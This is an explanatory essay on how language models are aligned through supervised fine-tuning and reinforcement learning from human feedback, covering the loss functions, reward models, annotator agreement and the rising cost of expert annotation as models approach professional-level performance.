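# Aligning language models with supervised fine-tuning and human feedback, and why expert annotation becomes so expensive

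## What alignment training is for and where human judgement enters

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers train a text-predicting system to do what people ask, truthfully and without causing harm. Most current methods rely on human judgements. People write answers for the model to imitate, or read two of its answers and mark the better one, and a training algorithm uses those judgements to adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. People paid to write, compare or grade answers are called annotators. When a task requires professional knowledge of a field such as medicine or contract law, developers need expert annotators.

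### From predicting text to following a request

Developers start from a pretrained model, a language model that has so far been trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" as an invented but realistic example of the prompts OpenAI's customers typed. Someone who types this wants five ideas. A pretrained model computes which text is likely to come next, and that could be five good ideas, but it could also be another exercise from a careers worksheet, or the rest of a forum post about a job that wore the writer out. Either of these last two may be an excellent prediction without being any use to the user.

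Better prediction alone does not make a model follow instructions. A larger model identifies more accurately which kind of document it is continuing, but if the most likely document is a worksheet, it continues the worksheet. Ouyang and colleagues therefore call the training objective misaligned, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

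A pretrained model already has much of the ability to answer. GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained model of 2020, could summarise code or answer questions about it if the user worded the prompt carefully. Yet on requests that customers had sent, annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version that had gone through alignment training to those of the original, which had 175 billion parameters. The two models shared an architecture and, apart from size, differed in the human data, so a modest amount of human judgement made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size.

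Ouyang and colleagues define the aim of alignment training as making a model act in accordance with the user's intention, including intentions the user never spells out, such as wanting the truth and not wanting abuse. They summarise this aim with three adjectives from Askell and colleagues (2021): helpful, honest and harmless. These can conflict. A full and accurate answer to someone who asks how to open a neighbour's lock helps the asker but may harm the neighbour. In practice, people decide such cases when they write the annotators' instructions and when annotators mark one answer as better than another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure therefore aligns the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and themselves, rather than to human values at large.

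### The pipeline in outline

Annotators first write demonstrations, which are example answers, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to imitate them. This produces the first version of the policy, as the model being trained is usually called when it is treated as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy then generates several answers to each prompt in a new set, and annotators make comparisons, judging which of two answers is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements by scoring individual answers. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. Training on comparisons this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The optimisation step needs prompts but no new human labels, because the reward model scores the answers. Developers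 can then collect new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the cycle.

For the InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000 for optimisation. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. On tasks where answers should use only information from a supplied text, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%. Toxic output fell by about a quarter when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but the researchers found no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. The preference figures come mainly from people whose judgements had trained the models, which could have biased the results, but annotators who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT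 at about the same rate.

Before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano and colleagues (2017) developed it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) then applied it to language, first to continue text in a given style and then to write summaries. In all these tasks, people can recognise a good result more easily than a programmer can define one. InstructGPT extended the method to almost anything a customer might ask, where it still relied on the assumption that a person can recognise the better answer.

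Developers now use "post-training" to mean all training after pretraining. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that it takes a rising share of computation. He describes RLHF as still the dominant way of using human preferences, alongside related methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. He also notes that a language model often supplies the rankings in place of a person, far more cheaply.

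### What an annotator's judgement counts as

When an annotator and a developer disagree about which of two answers is better, whether and why the developer should defer depends on the annotator's role. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority. The role also determines whom to hire and how to check their work.

Under extension, annotators judge cases on behalf of a developer who could judge them but lacks the time. They should therefore reach the verdicts the developer would, and the developer may overrule them when they don't. Coyne classifies InstructGPT as an example of extension. Its researchers wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. When selecting annotators, the researchers counted it against candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

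When annotation serves as evidence, the annotator knows something the developer does not. This may be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find an expression offensive. A developer who ignores the judgement makes a mistake in reasoning. Annotators should have expertise if they are judging facts, and the pool should resemble the community if they are reporting its opinion. Coyne's example is Anthropic's early work by Bai and colleagues (2022), who mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

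Annotators' authority depends on who they are. A representative group may have a right to settle how a system behaves, as a small legislature would, without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne does not think a lone crowdworker has this right. The group must be randomly selected or representative, and the developer must in some way have consented to be bound by it. Neither agreement with the developer nor agreement among the annotators makes sense as a quality check here, because the procedure exists to settle the public's disagreements.

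Existing pipelines often leave the annotator's role unstated. An annotator told to check that outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless could reasonably judge by company policy, their own convictions or the standards of their local community. Coyne suggests that this confusion may partly explain why annotators agree so little.

The distinction in this scheme that matters most for the cost of expertise is between questions of correctness and questions of value. Whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine is a question of correctness. The right dose doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a pharmacist's judgement is better evidence about it than a passer-by's. There is no such standard for whether the model should sound excited or neutral, and Coyne leaves that choice mostly to the developer, whose product it is. His political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020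 US election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but whether to decline is a separate question, which he assigns to a representative public in which an expert's opinion counts the same as anyone else's.

The line is less clear than these examples suggest. For sensitive or difficult values, Coyne would favour annotators with relevant expertise or judgement, and he allows that a developer might exclude the others. Harm is also partly a factual matter. A toxicologist knows what a compound does to a liver, and people in a vulnerable position may foresee injuries that outsiders miss. The defensible claim is therefore only that a top expert has no special standing on questions of value where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard decides between them.

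A single comparison can also involve both kinds of judgement. An annotator may prefer one of two answers about a sleeping pill because it gives the right dose or because its warning is kinder, but the reward model receives only the preference. Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own annotators and instructions. He concedes that this takes more computation and leaves open how to weigh the dimensions against each other.

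Still, the scarcity of experts matters mainly when annotators are checking whether an answer is correct. Only knowledge qualifies someone to do this, and fewer people have it as the questions get harder. A developer who wants better labels on contested values would do better to spend money on a larger or more representative pool of annotators than on more eminent ones.

### Near expert level, task by task

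A model is near expert level on a task when its answers are about as good as those of leading professionals. The term applies to individual tasks because a model can be near expert level on one part of a job and far below it on another. Existing tests measure this imperfectly, partly because the professionals who take part are seldom leading ones.

The most direct comparison comes from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks from a range of occupations. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reports that at the test's launch, blind graders rated the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human expert 47.6% of the time across 220 tasks. Updated results later put the top model at roughly 74%, which is past parity on these tasks. The grading is imprecise, though. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites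 a figure of 71% for how often human experts agreed with each other on the test's core subset.

OpenAI's more recent figures do not extend that series or show how a professional would have done. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives results on a variant of the test as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another as chess ratings rank players. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points above its predecessor on an internal successor to the test called GDPval v2.

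In mathematics, scores are close to the maximum. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a collection of advanced problems from the research institute Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, has 83.0% in the same table. These percentages measure how many problems each model solved and don't compare the models with mathematicians, but at scores this high, fewer people could find GPT-6 Astra's remaining mistakes.

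*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a comparison between AI models and accountants. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with expert-made data, hired 12 junior accountants to do four simplified tasks. They averaged about 37%, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the human average. The study was tiny and tested only junior accountants, so it doesn't show how the model compares with a senior partner.

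Models do much worse on longer, messier work. The Remote Labor Index tests them on freelance projects against the work of paid professionals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, met that standard on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best model when the index first appeared. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report a top score of 12% on *GDPx*, a test in eleven high-value fields. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO. The finance assignment is a mock private equity deal in which the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. A low pass rate does not by itself show how far a model falls short of a professional, who might fail some of these assignments too, and safety filters lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Even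 so, the same generation of models can have a perfect record on short accounting exercises and score zero on a long finance assignment.

Much of the difference depends on how much the task specifies. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in tests such as GDPval are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that a model can do the whole job. Performance is also uneven within a single occupation. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents, working alone, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve finished models. A developer might need a leading specialist to improve on the agents' monitoring, while an ordinary competent engineer could still correct their serving code.

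The accounting result shows why this range could be a problem for annotation. Someone who scores 37% on a task will struggle to mark the work of a model that scores 100%, unless checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A developer who still wants human labels must find a better accountant, and probably buy more of that accountant's time. The claim to be examined is that human annotation of correctness therefore becomes prohibitively expensive as a model approaches the level of top experts. "Prohibitively" can mean that a correct label costs more than any developer will pay, or that nobody can supply one at any price. Even if each label is very expensive, the total bill may not be large if a few labels are enough.

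## Supervised fine-tuning on written answers

In supervised fine-tuning, each demonstration pairs a prompt with an answer that a person wrote or edited. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its open model of that name, includes two examples in which an annotator wrote both the prompt and the answer. The first is a request for a poem to help someone remember the first ten elements, answered with a rhyme that runs from hydrogen to neon. The second is a demand for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, answered with a polite refusal. The data contain only text for the model to copy, with no bad answers or grades.

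### How one written answer changes the model

Training software first joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence of tokens, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this format the chat template. Once trained on enough examples, the model produces an answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and ends it with the closing marker.

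The model then predicts each token from the ones before it, just as in pretraining. The difference is that developers ignore its predictions inside the prompt, a step called masking. The model still reads the prompt, but training does not teach it to write prompts. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

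Here x is the prompt, y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the written answer, y_{<t} are the answer tokens before position t, and π_θ is the probability that the policy with parameters θ gives to the next token. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly this answer.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of France?" and the annotator has written "Paris", a full stop and the closing marker. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the loss before and after some training might look like this:

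| Answer token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Closing marker | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Whole answer | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.216 | 1.53 |

"Paris" starts with a low probability because, in ordinary web text, a quiz question is often followed by another quiz question. Multiplying the probabilities in each column gives the probability of the whole answer, which rises from 8% to nearly 22%. Adding the losses gives the loss for the whole answer, apart from rounding.

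To get from the first column to the third, the training algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The upward push on the score of the annotator's token is one minus that token's current probability, so less expected tokens get a larger push. "Paris" gets a push of 0.80, and the closing marker gets 0.20. Every other token's score gets a downward push equal to its own probability. Training therefore changes the model very little when it was already almost certain to give the annotator's answer.

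The loss does not depend on whether the written answer is true. If an annotator had mistakenly written "Lyon", to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the push towards "Lyon" would have been 0.99, stronger than the push towards the right answer in the table. One such mistake among thousands of good demonstrations does little damage, but the push is strongest for the mistakes the model was least likely to make.

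A low loss also doesn't show that the answers are good. The loss penalises any departure from the annotator's wording, even a better wording. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on their demonstrations for 16 passes. The loss on held-out demonstrations started rising after the first pass, which normally means that a model is memorising its training data, but further passes kept improving the ratings people gave its answers.

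### Who wrote the early demonstrations

At first, the InstructGPT researchers lacked even prompts, because customers seldom typed instructions into the original GPT-3. Annotators made up arbitrary tasks, wrote instructions with several worked examples, and wrote prompts based on the uses people had described when joining OpenAI's waiting list. Later prompts came from customers trying early versions of InstructGPT. The annotators, contractors whom OpenAI found through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts.

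The contractors' set of demonstrations was small even then. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one trained on the contractors' demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the public tasks and what customers wanted. Public collections tend to contain tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

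Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used a much smaller dataset, fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on exactly 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from well-rated Stack Exchange answers, wikiHow articles and short stories on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 in a consistent, helpful tone and took the last 50 from an existing research collection. Crowdworkers compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's answers of April 2023 in 43% of cases, and those of Google's Bard in 58%. They also tended to prefer them to answers from the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples.

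Zhou and colleagues explain this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training only teaches it which style and format to use with users. Their best evidence comes from testing the model in conversation. The 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained it again, it failed on one of 46. Thirty dialogues seem unlikely to have taught the model how to converse from nothing. Training a smaller model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve it, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised its average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

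I would not extend this result to correctness, though, because there is direct evidence against doing so. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* compared two ways of spending the same budget.

The 2024 paper fine-tuned one model on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and another on 1,000 examples of the task being tested, such as school mathematics problems. The second model did far better at the task. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to the mathematics problems, it chose the first model's more often, although many of them were wrong. A thousand demonstrations can teach a model a style that wins comparisons even when its answers are wrong, and LIMA's main results also come from comparing answers.

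For Llama 2, Meta started with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and of poor quality. It set aside millions of these examples and had annotators from outside vendors write new demonstrations, stopping at 27,540, about twice as many as InstructGPT used. Results improved notably, but data from different vendors led to markedly different models, so Meta had to check the demonstrations it bought.

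### Who writes them now

People no longer seem to write most of the answers in open recipes. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, sets of around 10,000 human-written examples gave the best results. A few years later, large sets of model-written answers work best on most tasks. He estimates that returns diminish quickly beyond around a million prompts.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data, and its models show the change in scale. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2's SFT used 939,000 examples. Its successor, Olmo 3, used 2.1 million, more than seventy times as many as Llama 2. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused Olmo 3's recipe, reproduces the breakdown. The examples include about 302,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real users' exchanges with ChatGPT, along with 228,000 examples of tool use and 186,000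 of Python programming. OpenAssistant, a collection written by volunteers, supplies 7,132, or about a third of one per cent.

The breakdown is by dataset, so it does not give an exact split between human and machine authors. In WildChat, a person typed the prompt and a model wrote the answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the institute's team replaced some older answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. Paying people to rewrite 300,000 human-written answers would cost more than generating new ones with a model.

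People still work on smaller, more selective datasets. For the version of Llama 3 that interprets images, Meta assembled a small dataset in which either people or its best models had rewritten and verified every sample. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training on it significantly raised human evaluators' ratings of the answers, while benchmark scores held steady.

### When the model writes as well as the annotator

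Meta's team had noticed the reason for this shift while checking Llama 2's data. On 180 examples, they compared the annotators' answers with those of the model they had just fine-tuned, and were surprised that the model's were often competitive. They concluded that annotators' time would be better spent comparing answers, and later collected more than a million comparisons.

A check of 180 examples by the model's own developers is weak evidence, but the training loss gives a good reason to expect the pattern. The loss trains the model to imitate each demonstration, so a demonstration helps if it is better than what the model would have written and does harm if it is worse. As the model improves, fewer annotators can write a better answer, and those who can have to work harder on it. Demonstrations are therefore the first kind of human label to lose value.

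*Llama 2* makes a stronger claim, that the writing ability of the most skilled annotators caps the performance of a model trained this way. The paper offers no experiment to support this, and taken literally the claim is too strong. A model brings knowledge from pretraining that its annotators may lack, so an annotator's example of a clear answer on one subject may help the model give clear answers on subjects the annotator knows nothing about.

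A model can also average out its annotators' errors. Suppose 100 annotators answer the same question about a drug dose, and 70 give the right dose while the other 30 are spread evenly over six wrong ones. The loss is lowest when the model assigns a probability of 70% to the right dose and 5% to each wrong one. A model that samples from these probabilities makes mistakes as often as the annotators did. If it always gives its most likely answer instead, it is right every time on such questions, while a typical annotator is right on 70% of them.

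This works only if the errors are scattered. If sixty of the hundred people learned an outdated dose from the same textbook, that dose will be the most likely answer, and hiring another thousand people who learned from it will not help.

### Estimating each annotator's expertise

Ordinary SFT gives every annotator's work the same weight. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, try to do better by estimating how reliable each annotator is during the fine-tuning itself, without any answer key. Their method covers tasks where the annotator picks one of K fixed options. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a blind guess:

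$$P(\text{annotator picks } y) = \beta \, p_y + (1-\beta) \times \frac{1}{K}$$

Here p_y is the probability that the model gives to option y for the question, and β is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1, with a separate value for each annotator. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If an annotator's labels often conflict with a pattern that fits the other labels and the model's existing knowledge, the easiest way to account for them is to lower that annotator's β and attribute the labels to guessing.

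If a question has four options and the model gives the annotator's label a probability of only 0.05, ordinary SFT applies the full correction. Under REALM, a trusted annotator with a β of 0.9 still produces about 64% of that correction, while an untrusted one with a β of 0.1 produces about 2%.

The researchers first tried this on real crowdworkers' labels, using Flan-T5 models of 250 and 780 million parameters. On three datasets where annotators varied widely in quality, REALM beat every alternative in all twelve set-ups, with an average lead of 2.9 percentage points over the best alternative. When each Wikipedia comment had a single label for whether it was a personal attack, the smaller model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM, against 84.7% with ordinary SFT. On a related dataset about toxicity, taking a majority vote first gave a worse model than training on all the conflicting labels.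 Ghiasvand and colleagues had built the annotator pools from the most and least accurate workers, which favours a method that distinguishes between them. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made no real difference.

Their experiments with simulated annotators also tested averaging. In the hardest set-up, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time, so only about 37% of the labels were correct. Each question had just one label, so any averaging had to happen across questions. On science questions with four options, a 780-million-parameter model trained with ordinary SFT still scored 61.4%, compared with 71.6% when every label was correct. The wrong labels were spread over three options, so the right one remained the most common. On a test with two options, all the errors fell on the same wrong answer, and ordinary SFT reduced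 the model's score to 26.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. REALM scored 69.7% on the science questions and 76.5% on the two-option test.

So a model can do much better than its average label. Even with perfect labels, no model reached 90%, so the experiment does not show a model overtaking its best annotator. Across all the simulations, REALM beat ordinary SFT in 152 of 162 configurations, by 5.0 points on average.

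The method has two drawbacks for expert annotation. First, as Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge, it needs a fixed list of options. A blind guess has no obvious equivalent when the answer could be any essay, so REALM cannot yet weigh demonstrations like those that trained InstructGPT. Second, a specialist's correct labels look like noise if they regularly contradict both the other annotators and the model. A specialist whose other labels look reliable might keep a high β, but the method gives each person a single value for the whole task, and that value falls as the disagreements become more frequent. The researchers did not test this case.

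### No signal for a better answer

Averaging can remove mistakes that annotators do not share, but it cannot show the model that some answer is better than all the ones they wrote. Suppose that, for some prompt, the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the annotator's answer, 0.3 to a better one and 0.4 to a worse one. The loss falls as the probability of the annotator's answer rises, and is lowest when that probability reaches 1. The better and worse answers both lose probability because the annotator wrote neither. Lambert contrasts this with RLHF, which indicates which of two whole responses is better and which kind to avoid.

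More demonstrations can make this worse by narrowing the range of what the model writes. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time" and had another model label each story's setting, genre, main character and so on. Larger pretrained models told more varied stories, but among the versions that companies had trained to follow instructions, larger models generally told less varied ones. Companies apply several kinds of training to such models, so SFT may not be the only cause. But variety also fell in the researchers' own SFT runs as they added examples, and it fell most in the models that fitted the examples most closely.

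Their remedy is to attach short descriptions of topic and content to documents during pretraining, then mask those descriptions during SFT. Fine-tuning can then change how the model writes with little effect on what it writes about. On the story test, this closed roughly 85% of the gap in variety for a 2.5-billion-parameter model. Because the method changes pretraining, a developer cannot simply add it to a finished model.

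Demonstrations can still teach a strong model behaviour it lacks, such as a new format for calling a software tool, and Zhou and colleagues' 30 dialogues suggest that a few may be enough. They are less promising for professional work the model already does well. Fine-tuning Claude Opus 5 on demonstrations from the junior accountants it outperformed in Mercor's study would mostly teach it their errors. A developer would need an accountant who can improve on the model's own answer, and would have to check separately that the accountant can do so, because the SFT loss rewards the model equally for imitating either kind of accountant.

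## Comparisons and the reward model

An annotator who can no longer write a better answer than the model may still be able to recognise one. Many people who couldn't write a decent sonnet can tell which of two is better. Lambert's *Preference Data* treats this gap between judging and writing as a core reason comparisons work so well. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) expected comparisons to work better than demonstrations for tasks where a good answer takes great skill or a long time to write.

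The better answer in a comparison doesn't have to be good. If one answer gives ten times the right dose of a medicine and the other gives slightly too much, an annotator can mark the second as better, and the model can learn from the pair even though both answers are wrong. Judging an answer is much easier than writing one for some tasks, but not for all. A reader can judge a short poem in a minute, but checking a tax calculation may mean redoing it.

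### What an annotator sees and records

Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old is about to go on his first date, cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and wants tips. One model's summary mentions the girl and the beach and asks what to bring. Another's adds that this is his first date, that they are cycling and that he is nervous. Before seeing a post, annotators wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because ambiguities are easy to miss after reading the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other.

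In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's early models, which gave two answers at every turn. The worker picked the better answer and the conversation continued from it, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

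Ouyang and colleagues collected more judgments for each prompt. Annotators rated every answer from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked between four and nine answers, with ties allowed. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as independent examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. The 36 pairs from one ranking therefore probably provide much less information than 36 separate comparisons.

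*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a more recent open dataset from NVIDIA. Its annotators rated each pair of answers on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or rejected both as invalid. They justified each choice in a sentence or two, and could search the web but not consult a language model. On average, they read about 6,000 characters of conversation and answers per comparison, or roughly a thousand words.

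Training usually discards most of this detail and keeps only which answer the annotator preferred. Bai and colleagues, for example, left out comparisons with the weakest stated preference and weighted the rest equally.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model that has already been through SFT. They replace the last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. The starting model matters because a reward model with less knowledge than the policy cannot detect the policy's mistakes. Meta built its reward models from versions of the chat model, and *Llama 2* explains that a mismatch in knowledge could lead a reward model to favour invented facts.

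Annotators supply only winners and losers, so training needs a rule that connects those to scores. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88 and a lead of three gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged zero.

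Training then makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by reducing this loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2, it predicts that an annotator will choose A with a probability of 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chooses A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chooses B.

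Training pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's down with equal strength. That strength is one minus the probability the model gave the annotator's choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, the strength is 0.27 when the label is A and 0.73 when it is B. As in SFT, a mistaken label therefore has the most effect when the model was confidently right.

If 73 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B, the average loss over their labels is lowest when the reward model scores A about one point higher. Disagreement therefore shrinks the gap, but the model can still learn which answer is usually better. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted people's choices correctly about as often as its scores implied, while one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident.

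A single score still loses information. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is zero, the same as if nobody could tell the answers apart. Scores also cannot represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert notes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that such cycles can occur when choices are complex, and that people's preferences also change during and after labelling.

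Meta recovered some of the discarded detail by having annotators rate their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". The team subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, using a larger margin for clearer preferences. If the margin were one point, the correctly labelled pair above would have a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31, so training would push the scores further apart. The change made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs that were easy to separate.

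### Dataset sizes and agreement

The best-known general datasets differ greatly in size, and their creators measured agreement in different ways:

| Source | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 72% between annotators; 77% between annotators and researchers on a subset |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts | 72.6% between training annotators |
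| Bai and colleagues | About 118,000 for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmfulness | About 63% between crowdworkers and researchers |
| *Llama 2* | 1,418,091 | Higher on clearly different answers than on similar ones |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476, each with three to five annotators | Weighted kappa of 0.89 after filtering |

The InstructGPT rankings contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, depending on how many answers each annotator ranked and how many ties they allowed.

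Agreement of 73% between two annotators is not impressive, because two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Suppose every pair had a right answer and annotators made mistakes independently. Agreement of 73% would then mean that each annotator was right about 84% of the time, because both would be right on 71% of pairs and both wrong on another 2 or 3%. Even a perfect judge would match only 84% of the labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the labels from annotators whose work they had trained on and 69.6% of those from other annotators.

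Much of the disagreement arises because the pairs are hard to compare, not because annotators are careless. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take four points. When they discussed the comparison first, they agreed about 95% of the time. However, discussion takes far longer than a click, and it can lead a group to agree on the wrong answer.

Bai and colleagues' figure of 63% is lower partly because they selected crowdworkers by checking how well they wrote, not whether their labels were right. Their largest reward model, trained on those labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. That comparison used only about 320 examples, but the result fits the averaging effect seen in SFT.

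The HelpSteer3 figure is not comparable with the others because it is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It also describes data from which Wang and colleagues had already removed the worst disagreements. For each pair, they kept the three annotations that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those differed by more than two points. The project used more than 6,400 annotators. Those working on science questions needed a relevant degree, and those working on programming needed work experience.

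A label is more reliable when several people judge the same pair. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three annotators, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But labelling every pair this way would have tripled the number of judgements, so they usually collected one judgement per pair and used the time to label more pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did the same because of cost. Stiennon and colleagues also found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones for training the reward model but still worth keeping, and that leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others brought no improvement.

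### What more comparisons buy

Additional comparisons improve the reward model less and less. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons and found that each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. A gain of five points would therefore take about 4.5 doublings, or roughly 23 times as many comparisons, which would increase 64,000 to about 1.5 million. Annotators had already spent thousands of hours on their dataset.

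This projection goes well beyond the three doublings they measured, but the larger datasets give no reason to expect better than a logarithmic curve. Bai and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern, with about the same gain each time the data was multiplied. Meta's reward models were still improving when it finished collecting its 1.4 million comparisons. A larger reward model can replace some of the labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' tests, doubling the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points, so a model about seven times as large would gain the same five points.

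The reward model's accuracy matters only because it helps the policy give better answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable improvement in those answers grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided that training also moves the policy far enough from its starting point. By that rule, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases the improvement by only about 11%.

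Their explanation treats training as a search for the best answer among those that the comparisons cover. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 random answers will on average be 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 will be 2.5 above, and the best of 10,000 only 3.9. Each further improvement therefore requires many more answers. With noisy labels, the improvement that the theory guarantees is smaller but still grows at the same rate.

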